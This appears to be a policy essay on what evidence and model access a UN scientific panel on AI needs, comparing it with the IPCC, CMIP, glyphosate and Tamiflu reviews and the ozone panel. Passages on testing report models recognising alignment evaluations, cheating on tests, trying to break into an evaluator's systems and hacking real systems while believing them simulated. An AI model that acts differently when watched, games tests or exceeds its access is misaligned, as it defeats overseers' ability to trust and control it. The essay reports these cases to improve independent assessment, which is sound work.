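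Reading such a document takes far less work than testing a model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight, on the internal report alone, and Anthropic made no redactions to it. Expert readers can also catch weak reasoning. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that had problems with its sample size and framing. METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

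An outsider's request for raw records can reveal something a company does not know about its own models. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had broken into real systems during a hacking test, and found three. Staff found a fourth while assembling transcripts requested by METR, an outside organisation, when they noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. No panel could read 481 million transcripts, so it would have to build its own search tools or trust the company's, and in this case the company's tool was one of the models under investigation. These were mostly records of tests and training. The UN Panel would learn more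 about jobs, education or companionship from anonymised records of customers' use, and few of its members would need technical training to interpret a good summary.

Even with all this material, METR could not determine why the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when its analysis includes models from other developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Comparable records from the other companies might show which explanation is right, but METR had an agreement only with Anthropic.

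### Models not yet released

Access to unreleased models shows how far the frontier has moved beyond what the public can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from a single jump. Adding recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that argument no longer works. METR did this without unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models or internal systems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. An assessment body could likewise learn a lot about the size of the gap from a dated table of internal scores.

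Hands-on tests before a release are meant to help decide whether it should go ahead. That decision may be due in a week or two, so a body that reports once a year can hardly contribute to it. The tested version may also differ from the one customers get, since developers often keep changing a model in the last weeks before release.

### Models that recognise tests

Hands-on testing assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in real use, which is now doubtful. UK AISI ran an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation. Anthropic's figure of 43% is not directly comparable, because it comes from different tests and counts only cases in which the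 recognition affected a choice.

A model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. But when it considers that possibility in 96% of cases, only about 40 cases in 1,000 are left for comparison, and those are probably unusual in other ways too. If the model behaves well throughout, the assessor can't tell whether it behaves well in general or only when it suspects a test.

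The bias can also run in the opposite direction. In the hacking incident, Mythos 5 did harm while reasoning that its targets were simulated, so that belief may have made its behaviour worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

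Tests of ability are less affected than tests of conduct when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the network was real. High scores can still mislead, because models sometimes cheat. In one UK AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. UK AISI now uses a monitor to look for cheating and treats the number of cases it finds as a lower bound. A panel that received only the final scores would not know whether anyone had checked for cheating.

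### Staff, time and methods

Some of the methods are too new to give a panel many firm answers, even with access. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques for monitoring models as new and their limits as poorly understood. A well-funded laboratory can try several methods and see which results hold up, but a panel that has to report a finding to governments can't do so as easily.

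The work also takes more hours than the UN Panel is likely to have. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, for a single question at a single company. If five members of the Panel each gave half a day a week, together they would supply half a full-time person. The same study would take them five times as long, or 55 weeks, which is longer than the interval between their annual reports. They could hire staff, but the Assembly gave the Panel no new money for that. They would also need computing. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

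Testing at UK AISI takes a whole organisation. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) names more than 40 contributors, about as many people as sit on the entire UN Panel. After the hacking incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and several of its teams worked on better controls with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It could not resume most of its testing until the end of September, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The UN Panel's forty members, who have other jobs, probably could not handle an incident like that.

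The Panel may be as short of expertise as it is of time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced the arrangement with METR, says evaluators need, among other things, the expertise to see how an evaluation can go wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that when the six moved into Anthropic's offices, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The Panel has computer scientists who could run some of these tests, but its members also cover law, economics and child safety, and only a minority could help much in a laboratory.

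Which kinds of access are worth requesting depends partly on what the panel's members could use themselves. Forty part-time experts could read internal test reports, question the people who wrote them and compare companies' methods. They would need another organization's staff for most of what they could learn from the weights or from an interface without safeguards.

### What open-weight models already allow

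Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all the access to the model itself that AL3 provides, with no agreement to sign and no deadline. Researchers can publish whatever they find, and others can repeat the work on the same weights. Much of the evidence for white-box methods comes from open-weight models, including research cited by Charnock and colleagues in which these methods uncovered harmful behaviour that prompts had missed. An assessment body could draw on this work now, or encourage more of it. But open-weight releases usually lack the information that AL3 includes, because developers often keep the training data and internal test results to themselves.

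The methods carry over fairly well to closed models. A technique that reliably detects a planted backdoor in an open model is worth trying on a closed one. Models from different companies also share some failures. Järviniemi and colleagues found results in other providers' models that were similar to those for Mythos 5, though less pronounced.

Specific figures from an open model are a poor guide to a closed one, because two models with different training data and safety training can differ widely on the same test. A closed product also includes filters, tools and monitoring that the open model lacks, so a study of open weights can't show how well those protections work. The strongest models are mostly closed, so such a study may also miss behaviours that appear only above a certain level of ability.

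Assessors who study only open-weight models can miss problems in closed ones, such as models recognizing when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. One of them, V4 Pro from DeepSeek, a company known for open-weight models, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. Someone studying the problem in Chinese open-weight models a few months earlier would have concluded that it hardly existed, although it was already common in closed American models. A failure in an open model is therefore a good reason to look for it in closed ones, but its absence is very little evidence that closed models don't have it.

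## What the climate panel comparison shows

The most obvious argument against giving an AI panel special access is that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) manages with published literature, so an AI panel should be able to as well. The IPCC, founded in 1988, is probably the best-known assessment body in the world, and it has no laboratory. Whether the argument holds depends on where the IPCC's literature comes from.

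### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's authors assess what other people have found. In a fact sheet on its sources, the IPCC (2024) explains that it does no research, runs no models and takes no measurements of climate or weather.

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline for member governments to decide on. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau picks the authors for each of three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. The authors write a first draft for other experts to review, then a second for experts and governments, and each review normally lasts about eight weeks. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the much longer chapters, without debating each line, and the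 authors stay responsible for the content.

A full assessment by the climate panel typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The sixth and latest cited more than 66,000 sources.

A government that has approved every line of a summary will find it hard to disown later. But governments can also hold up the work. By October 2026 they had failed at six meetings in a row to agree when the next three reports should come out. Some want all three in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others object that this leaves the authors less than three years, since the IPCC selected them only in August 2025 (Bomzan 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). In early December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until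 March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, co-chair of its physical science working group, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading".

IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, is somewhat looser. Governments set the scope of its assessments and approve the summaries, usually in less detail than at the IPCC, and it forms and dissolves working groups as it needs them. It also draws on indigenous and local knowledge. Oweke gives its cycle as three years, which is still three times as long as the UN Panel has for a report.

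### What the IPCC accepts as evidence

An annex to the IPCC's procedures sets out which sources its authors may use. Peer-reviewed work has priority. Authors may also cite conference proceedings and reports from governments, companies and research institutions, but they have extra responsibility for checking their quality. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and "personal communications of scientific results" are not acceptable.

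The climate panel's rules allow unpublished material. An author who wants to use a document that the public can't get must send a copy to the working group's support staff. The co-chairs must show it to any reviewer who asks during the review, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case someone later alleges an error. Drafts are confidential during the review, so a document can pass through the whole process without becoming public, and readers of the finished report have to trust that some reviewer asked to see it.

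Under these rules, an AI panel could use a developer's system card, a kind of industry report. It could not use blog posts, some of which the Safety Report cites, or anything a company scientist told a working group in a briefing. It could use an internal test report only if the developer let the panel keep a copy and show it to every reviewer who wanted it. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study of AI research would not qualify, because Anthropic's concern was that other developers might read it.

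Line-by-line approval would make it even harder for the IPCC to use confidential evidence, because its 195 member governments would have to either see the evidence behind a sentence or approve the sentence on trust. The UN Panel has no such approval step, so it could use confidential evidence more easily, and fewer people would be in a position to object.

The IPCC's rule on unpublished documents would still make a good default for the UN Panel, which has no rule of its own yet. The rule separates evidence that is merely unpublished from evidence that only a small circle may inspect. But the IPCC can be this strict because its authors, for reasons outside the IPCC itself, rarely need a secret document.

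### Who runs the climate models

Much of the modelling research that the IPCC assesses comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), part of the World Climate Research Programme. Many institutions have built their own climate models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and CMIP gives them a common set of experiments. In one standard experiment, each group abruptly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its simulated atmosphere and records how the climate responds. Because every group makes the same change, researchers can trace differences in the results largely to differences between the models.

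The groups then publish their output in a common format through a shared archive. The register for the project's sixth phase, WCRP-CMIP's *CMIP6_CVs*, lists models from French and Australian institutions, among many others. Scientists who did not help run any of the models download the output and write papers about it, and the IPCC's authors assess the papers. IPCC authors never need a modelling centre's permission to look at its results.

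This openness came gradually. In the fifth phase of CMIP, all the output was available for non-commercial research, but only about three-quarters of the models had output that could also be used commercially. In the sixth phase, the British Met Office and its partners released data under a licence that required people who built on it to share their own work on the same terms. That put some users off, according to UKESM's *Licensing of Met Office, NERC and UM Partners*, a notice from the UK's earth-system modelling project, and every group in the sixth phase later agreed to looser terms. Since October 2022 the standard licence has required little more than credit, as Earth System Science Data's *CMIP products' licence updated to CC BY 4.0* (2022) announced.

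The project also plans around the IPCC's calendar. *An evolving CMIP7 and Fast Track in support of future climate assessment* (Dunne et al., 2025) describes the Assessment Fast Track, a short list of priority experiments for the project's seventh phase. One purpose of the Fast Track is to produce results in time for the next IPCC assessment (CMIP, 2025).

### Testing the argument

The IPCC works from published literature, but this doesn't show that an AI panel could do the same, because the literature on frontier models mostly doesn't give as clear a view of its subject as the climate literature does.

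Nobody owns the atmosphere, so a government that distrusts another country's temperature records can put up its own weather stations. A frontier model belongs to a company, which decides who may examine it. Climate models also differ from AI models because they are tools for studying something else. If one centre refused to share its results, researchers could study the same climate with another centre's model, but they could learn little about a model that OpenAI had closed off completely by testing one from Google. The comparison does hold for jobs, schools and elections, which no developer owns and which economists and others can study with their usual methods. Those subjects make up a large part of the UN Panel's remit.

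Climate models are also run by public research institutes, weather services and universities, often with government money, while AI developers run most of the tests on their own best models. Governments have their own interests, but those of Australia, France and South Korea differ, so a bias in one country's climate model would show up against the others. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and academia 15, and that the share of AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022. Even if developers gave outsiders full access to their models, there might not be enough independent researchers to study them.

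Climate science and AI differ less in how open their outputs are. Anyone with an account can get answers from a frontier model in seconds, whereas running a full climate model takes a supercomputer. Independent groups already run the same benchmarks on many companies' public models. But AI has no archive to which every developer contributes results from agreed experiments, including results for versions that customers can't use. The CMIP licence covers a climate model's output and doesn't oblige anyone to hand over the model itself. The climate precedent is therefore a weak argument for sharing weights and a much stronger one for sharing test results.

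The speed of AI progress also counts against the comparison. The physics that governs the climate doesn't change, so a good simulation from ten years ago can still be informative. According to a May 2026 notice, groups could publish data from CMIP's new phase from 1 June (CMIP 2026). None of the four timetables that governments discussed in October has the IPCC's report on physical science coming out before April 2028, and three put it in May, 23 months after the data could first be published. The UN Panel cites doubling times of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. At those rates, the length would grow in 23 months by a factor of about 10 (2^(23/7)) to 54 (2^(23/4)). The upper figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but even the lower one would make a report on AI agents with the same delay badly out of date when it appeared.

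*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at which 22 experts discussed the IPCC as a model for AI. Participants saw the appeal of an overarching body that draws together many independently built risk models. But they thought that the IPCC's reliance on consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change. A similar body for AI would face developers with strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to give low estimates of their systems' risks.

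The pressure would come at a different stage, however. In the IPCC it is strongest at the end, when governments negotiate the summary. They can't change the underlying papers, and a reader who suspects that a sentence has been weakened can compare it with the chapter. A developer that runs the tests and chooses which results to publish influences the evidence at the beginning. An AI panel could then summarise the literature honestly and still produce a skewed report, and comparing the summary with the chapters would not reveal the problem.

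### Open evidence or access for the panel

The IPCC doesn't need to do its own research because many other scientists study the climate and publish what they find. Its example therefore doesn't show that the present AI literature is good enough. But it doesn't follow that an AI panel should get direct access to frontier models instead. IPCC authors have no privileged access to climate models and would gain little from it. The IPCC precedent supports opening evidence to researchers in general and letting the panel read their work.

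That would have two advantages over giving access to a panel alone. Several research groups could analyse the same results and catch each other's mistakes, and the UN Panel would not have to do research that resolution 79/325 may not allow.

In an AI version of CMIP, scientists from several countries might agree on a set of tests. Every developer would run them on its leading models, or let someone else do so, and the full outputs would go into a public archive before the Panel's cut-off date. These tests could measure much of what the Panel wants to know, such as how often models make things up, how well they work in less common languages and how long a software task they can finish.

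Getting developers to take part would be hard. Climate groups have a reason to contribute, since PCMDI's *CMIP6* terms of use require users to credit them so that they can demonstrate their impact and secure further funding. An AI company has no funding agency to persuade, and a poor score next to a rival's could drive customers away. Some developers might join for their reputation or because their competitors had, but probably not all.

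Some outputs also should not be public. The complete record of a biological weapons test could include the dangerous instructions the test was meant to look for, a risk that rainfall simulations don't carry. Published test questions can also end up in the next model's training data, which would make its scores meaningless. Somebody therefore has to test for the most dangerous capabilities in private, and the climate precedent doesn't help decide who should do it.

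Time is also a difficulty. A quarter of the climate models still had restrictions in the fifth phase of the modellers' project, while the UN Panel's next report is due in May 2027. Open evidence seems the better long-term aim for most questions, but in the meantime a panel can reasonably ask for limited access to unpublished results.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

People who want an IPCC for AI have mostly borrowed from how the IPCC deals with governments, and have said less about the open research it relies on.

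In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget and colleagues thought that no single process could be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once, so they proposed a slow UN report and a faster annual one on advanced AI. They wanted scientists and governments to write the UN report together, much as they do at the IPCC, because governments are more willing to act on a text they have helped to write. Governments would have little say in the annual report beyond endorsing its questions. They considered three hosts for the annual report. A network of national institutes would know the most about frontier models but would represent few countries, most of them rich. The OECD had experience producing yearly technical reports but would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was less politically contentious but had weaker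 funding.

Governments adopted only part of this proposal. The Safety Report has narrowed its scope to roughly that of the proposed annual report, but it still has no permanent home. The UN Panel covers a wide range of subjects, as the paper recommended, but its experts report every year and no government approves their text. This makes it closer to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but don't approve. Pouget and colleagues thought that committee's approach would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and has less to do with economic and security disputes.

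Oweke sees both gains and losses in how the UN Panel differs from the IPCC. The long cycles of the climate and biodiversity bodies leave time for extensive review, while the Panel's thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports. Developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the Panel, but richer countries fiercely opposed it. A panel that answers to no government can publish findings that a developer's home country dislikes, but it has no government to press the developer for access to evidence on its behalf.

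Morse and colleagues tried to keep governments involved without giving each of them a veto. In their plan, a council of 40 states would approve the annual report, and the experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. With all 40 voting, 27 states would have to agree to an amendment and 14 could block one. A state that lost the vote could record its dissent in a footnote. The voting rule would deal with the IPCC's main political weakness, since a country with large AI developers could not delete an unwelcome finding by itself. It would not help with findings that never reach the draft because the evidence is private.

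The same gap affects a proposal to leave governments out. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesizing it and forming scientific consensus. He considers the Safety Report the best available synthesis but, writing before the UN Panel existed, thought that no one was seriously working on consensus. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to take this on with methods adapted from the IPCC, such as repeated discussion instead of voting and standard terms for degrees of uncertainty. The conference depends heavily on industry money, but he thinks it can manage the conflict of interest as it already does when reviewing papers. That seems optimistic, since a biased consensus could affect the policy of many countries rather than the fate of one paper.

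Bommasani also points out that NeurIPS received over 25,000 submissions in 2025 and that basic facts, such as what people use these models for, remain obscure. Better procedures for reaching agreement won't supply facts that only companies have. Many researchers at such a conference work for those companies and know some of the answers, but they can't publish them without their employer's consent.

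The two-report plan deals with this problem more directly than the other proposals. Pouget and colleagues recognised that insisting on peer-reviewed research, as bodies like the IPCC largely do, would exclude the most current information about frontier models. They suggested that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the national institutes, could collect companies' data and then filter, combine and anonymise it for wider use. The IPCC offers no example of such an intermediary, because climate modellers publish their own results.

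## Assessment bodies that use unpublished industry data

Companies that sell pesticides and medicines also pay for many of the tests and own the results. Climate scientists mostly don't face this problem, but an AI panel would be in much the same position as the assessors of these products. Some assessors refuse to rely on studies that the public can't read, while others read company files in confidence. Disputes over a weedkiller and a flu drug show the drawbacks of each approach. The panel set up under the ozone treaty instead includes industry's own experts.

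### Glyphosate

Between March 2015 and May 2016, three public bodies issued conclusions on whether glyphosate, the world's most widely used herbicide, causes cancer.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), called the herbicide glyphosate "probably carcinogenic". IARC's full evaluation, *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), explains that the agency relies only on data that are public and open to independent scientific review. Company studies could qualify, but IARC's experts left out some of the industry's animal studies because the only public data were summary tables in online supplements to journal articles, which lacked enough detail for an independent assessment.

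The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Commission on pesticides. Companies seeking to renew an approval send a dossier to one member state, in this case Germany, which writes a first assessment for EFSA and the other states to review. The dossier included full reports of unpublished company studies. The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), an expert group that recommends safe levels of pesticides in food, also uses unpublished studies.

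| Body and date | Animal evidence | Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, March 2015 | Published studies, and company studies as public reports had summarised them | Can glyphosate, or a product containing it, cause cancer at some exposure? | Probably carcinogenic |
| EFSA, November 2015 | Published studies and full company reports | Can glyphosate itself cause cancer? | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard |
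| JMPR, May 2016 | Published and unpublished studies | Will residues in food cause cancer? | Unlikely through diet |

WHO's *Food safety* (2016) explains the difference between its two bodies, IARC and JMPR, as one between assessing hazard and assessing risk. A hazard can cause harm at some level of exposure, whereas risk depends on how much of it people take in. By this distinction both bodies could be right, since a substance might cause cancer in someone who sprays it for decades and still be harmless as a trace in bread.

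This doesn't explain the disagreement between IARC and EFSA, because EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard. Replying to an open letter from scientists who had criticised it, EFSA quoted official guidance that there is "a strong link" between IARC's criteria and the EU's. However, IARC assessed glyphosate together with the products that contain it, while the EU assessed the pure substance and left the products to member states (EFSA, 2015). Some products damage DNA in tests where glyphosate alone does not, probably because of their other ingredients. EFSA thought this difference in what was assessed was the main reason the two bodies weighed the data differently.

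That is convincing for DNA damage but not for tumours in rats and mice, where both bodies relied on studies of glyphosate alone. The most detailed comparison of this evidence is *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a 2017 paper by José Tarazona, who headed EFSA's pesticides unit, and colleagues. IARC had one published rat study, which found no effect, and six company studies, which it knew only from summaries in older reports by JMPR and the US Environmental Protection Agency. The EU review had five more studies that it considered valid.

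The two bodies also interpreted the studies they shared differently. IARC saw significant effects in two rat studies and two mouse studies, and EFSA dismissed all four. In the mice, much depended on the choice of statistical test. A trend test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all the groups, while a pairwise test compares one dosed group with the undosed animals. Some of the mouse data showed a significant effect on the trend test but not on the pairwise test. EFSA also discounted effects that appeared only at doses high enough to poison the animals generally, and neither argument required confidential data.

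The extra studies mattered mainly as a check on consistency. IARC had two mouse studies and the EU had four, and a tumour that becomes more common in one study out of four looks more like chance than the same tumour in one out of two. Both used the same published papers for the human evidence, but IARC found "limited evidence" of a link with a cancer of the lymph system, while most of the EU's experts thought the data fell short even of that. So the unpublished studies probably explain only part of the disagreement about tumours. They mattered more for DNA damage, where EFSA said they formed the "core basis" of its review.

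Nature's *Debate rages over herbicide's cancer risk* (2015) called both findings "hugely controversial". All but one of the member states' experts had backed the European conclusion, but PAN Europe's *EFSA's (un-)scientific opinion* accused EFSA of copying the German assessment and the industry's dossier. EFSA could not refute this by inviting its critics to read the studies. JMPR's experts were unanimous. WHO had excluded anyone who had taken industry money for work on the chemicals under review, but it kept the experts' declarations of interest confidential, so outsiders had to trust WHO about both the studies and the experts' independence.

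The wider record only weakly supports critics' common suspicion that confidential evidence makes assessors lenient. Tarazona and colleagues compared the classifications of 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed. About half matched, while the EU was stricter on 14 and milder on 11. But IARC assessed eight of those 11 in recent volumes, so the gap may be growing, and Tarazona and colleagues were defending their own assessment.

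### How the glyphosate studies became public

Opponents of the European decision went to court to obtain the studies. One applicant had requested the two studies that EFSA used to set the acceptable daily intake. Four members of the European Parliament had asked for the methods and results sections of the unpublished cancer studies. EFSA refused both requests, partly because disclosure might harm the companies commercially and partly because it thought nobody needed those sections to verify its assessment. The EU's General Court annulled both refusals in March 2019, more than three years after EFSA's conclusion. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) explained in a press release on the two cases that the public has an interest in knowing what enters the environment and how it could affect the environment.

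The judges relied on a rule about emissions into the environment that has no obvious equivalent for software. Later legislation is more useful for AI. EU Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, requires EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit, apart from details it accepts as confidential. Companies and laboratories must also notify EFSA when they commission a study for an application, which makes it harder to leave out a study with unfavorable results. An AI panel could similarly ask developers to list the safety tests they plan to run on a model before they have the results, which would reveal little confidential information.

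The dispute over products and pure substances also has a close parallel in AI, because an assessor can examine either a model by itself or the product with its filters. Anthropic's release of one model in a restricted and a less restricted form shows how different these can be. Two panels that didn't specify which they meant could contradict each other even if they agreed on every test result.

### Tamiflu

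Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the flu drug oseltamivir (Roche's Tamiflu), because health agencies expected it to prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most claims of these benefits to a single 2003 analysis that pooled ten of Roche's own trials. The US drug regulator knew of the same trials and had concluded that they did not show that the drug reduced complications.

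Doshi and colleagues were reviewing the drug for Cochrane, a network of researchers who pool the results of medical trials. They had used journal articles, as such reviews normally do, but decided in 2009 that these were not enough. They wanted the clinical study reports that companies write for regulators. A report contains the trial's protocol, its analysis plan and large numbers of tables, and is about 100 times as long as the journal article, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Cochrane Review* collection. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a German analysis of 16 drug assessments. The analysis covered 12 basic items about each trial, such as how it allocated patients and what side effects occurred. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items and journal articles on 46%.

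Roche first declined in October 2009, saying that another group was already working on a similar analysis. It also offered a confidentiality agreement that would have required the reviewers to keep all the data, and even the agreement's existence, secret. They refused to sign. In December Roche promised in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to release full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days", but supplied only about 3,200 pages. Five more requests failed. Roche once told the reviewers they already had all the detail they needed, and EFSA later gave a similar answer to people who asked for the glyphosate studies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) released tens of thousands of pages in 2011 under freedom of information rules, but it had no full report for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never asked for one.

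Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published the finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, on 9 April 2014, more than four years after Roche's promise. It used over 160,000 pages of reports on 46 trials of Tamiflu and a similar drug. The team made 107 full reports public the same day, so anyone who doubted the review could check the sources.

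If the reviewers had accepted Roche's terms in 2009, they might have had the data during the pandemic. But they would have had to ask readers to accept a finding without its evidence, and could not have disclosed the terms on which they got the data. They chose to rely on incomplete evidence that others could check, and eventually got complete evidence that others could also check. They succeeded partly because a public regulator held copies of many of the files and had a legal duty to consider requests for them, whereas most AI test records have no such second copy.

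### What the full reports changed

The full reports led to little disagreement about Tamiflu's effect on symptoms. *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), the companion paper on Tamiflu alone, found that adults who took the drug felt better 16.8 hours sooner than those on placebo (95% interval 8.4 to 25.1 hours). A later Roche-funded analysis found that patients with confirmed influenza felt better about a day sooner.

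The claims about complications had much weaker support. The reviewers found no difference in hospital admissions among adults. There was one fewer case of pneumonia for every 100 people treated, but no report mentioned a laboratory test or scan to confirm the diagnosis. The effect was not statistically significant in the five trials that recorded pneumonia on a more detailed form.

The reports recorded serious adverse events in trials whose published papers didn't report any. The 2014 analysis estimated one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated and one of nausea for every 28. When people took the drug to prevent influenza, it cut symptomatic cases by 55% but caused roughly one extra psychiatric event for every 94 people. The psychiatric figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 36 to 1,538.

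Many health authorities were not persuaded. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept its recommendation, and Britain's drug-assessment institute did not expect to change its own, according to a timeline by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, whose director was one of the reviewers. England's chief medical officer said she would stockpile the drug again. Roche published a 69-page rebuttal.

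One dispute was over which patients to count. The Cochrane team counted everyone who had entered a trial, including people who turned out not to have influenza. The analysis funded by Roche also looked separately at confirmed cases, which seems reasonable for a flu drug, and found 63% fewer hospital admissions among them (9 among 1,591 treated patients, against 22 among 1,302 on placebo). But the Cochrane reviewers suspected that the drug altered patients' antibodies, which would distort the test for who had been infected. Hurt and Kelly (2016), in *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, broadly favoured the drug but found the result on admissions less convincing than the one on symptoms, because it included admissions for any cause.

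Their main objection to Cochrane's conclusions was that the trials had enrolled people with mild illness, so even a perfect analysis of them could not show whether the drug saved lives in hospital. Studies of hospital records, which are more open to bias than trials, suggested that it did. One analysis of more than 29,000 patients, again with funding from Roche, found that early treatment halved the odds of death.

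REMAP-CAP, an international randomised trial in intensive care, eventually tested this. Its results for 443 patients with severe influenza, presented on 10 June 2026, showed no benefit from the drug. Australian intensive care units were advised to pause its use before the results were public, according to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*. ContagionLive (2026) reported in September that the drug's critics saw a worrying signal in the deaths and claimed vindication, while its defenders wanted to see the full paper and thought treatment might have started too late. The 160,000 pages could not have settled the question, because none of the old trials had tested it.

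An AI panel can learn from the Cochrane team's choice of document. A developer's system card, however long, is like a journal article in that it contains what the company decided to report. The underlying test reports would show how many tests the company ran, which tests it left out of the card and how it defined a failure. The pneumonia result shows why definitions matter. If a developer reports that its model "refused" 99% of dangerous requests, an assessor needs to know who or what classified the answers as refusals.

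The affair also helped bring about EMA's policy of publishing companies' clinical data, adopted in October 2014. Citeline's *Big Win For EMA On Transparency* reports that the EU's highest court later upheld the agency's approach to disclosure. But EMA published nothing under the policy until October 2016, suspended it in December 2018 because of Brexit and built up a backlog of more than 1,800 applications. A small AI secretariat with no budget of its own could run into the same trouble with far fewer files.

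### The ozone panel

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises them on whether industry can do without a given chemical, and by when. The people who know this mostly work for firms that make refrigerators, foams, fire extinguishers or inhalers, so many of them sit on the panel and its specialist committees, alongside experts from governments and universities.

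Governments last overhauled the panel's terms of reference in 2012. Members sit as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or an employer. They declare their interests, which the treaty's secretariat publishes. They may have to withdraw from a discussion if they have a conflict of interest. The code of conduct also bars them from profiting from non-public information they learn through the work.

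A company engineer can help a committee without revealing a secret formula. She can say that a substitute works in small refrigerators but not in large ones, and colleagues from rival firms or from customers can contradict her. Readers of the report usually get the committee's judgment without the data behind it, so the committee members do most of the checking. For years, chemical makers also gave their sensitive production figures to an independent accountant, who published only the totals for scientists to use in estimating emissions.

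Governments acted on the panel's advice in 1990, when they agreed to end production of the main chemicals by 2000. Two years later, as substitutes proved easier to find than many expected, richer countries moved the date forward to 1994 for the halons in fire extinguishers and 1996 for the CFCs in refrigerators. The arrangement came under more strain when a committee had to judge countries' requests to keep using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant. Governments disagreed so sharply over these exemptions that they held an extraordinary meeting in 2004, and later that year they revised the committee's procedures.

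The ozone panel worked well partly because the companies' interests differed. A firm that exaggerated the difficulty of giving up CFCs could lose business to one that had a substitute to sell. AI developers also compete, and their engineers could probably give a panel good advice on how long a new safeguard would take to install or what it would cost, since a rival might already have installed it. The developers are less likely to correct each other about how dangerous frontier models are in general, because a high estimate could bring regulation on all of them. The accountant's method of publishing only totals would suit some AI data, such as energy use or the number of serious incidents. However, there are so few leading developers that a company could subtract its own figure from the total and guess at its rivals' figures.

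### Old records and new tests

A clinical study report is a fixed record of a single trial. If the investigators never took an X-ray, no later reader can find out who had pneumonia. But researchers can run a model again, often within days, with better questions and a stricter definition of failure. Twelve years passed between the Cochrane review and the trial in intensive care. Researchers could settle a disagreement about a model's score much sooner if both sides could test the same model.

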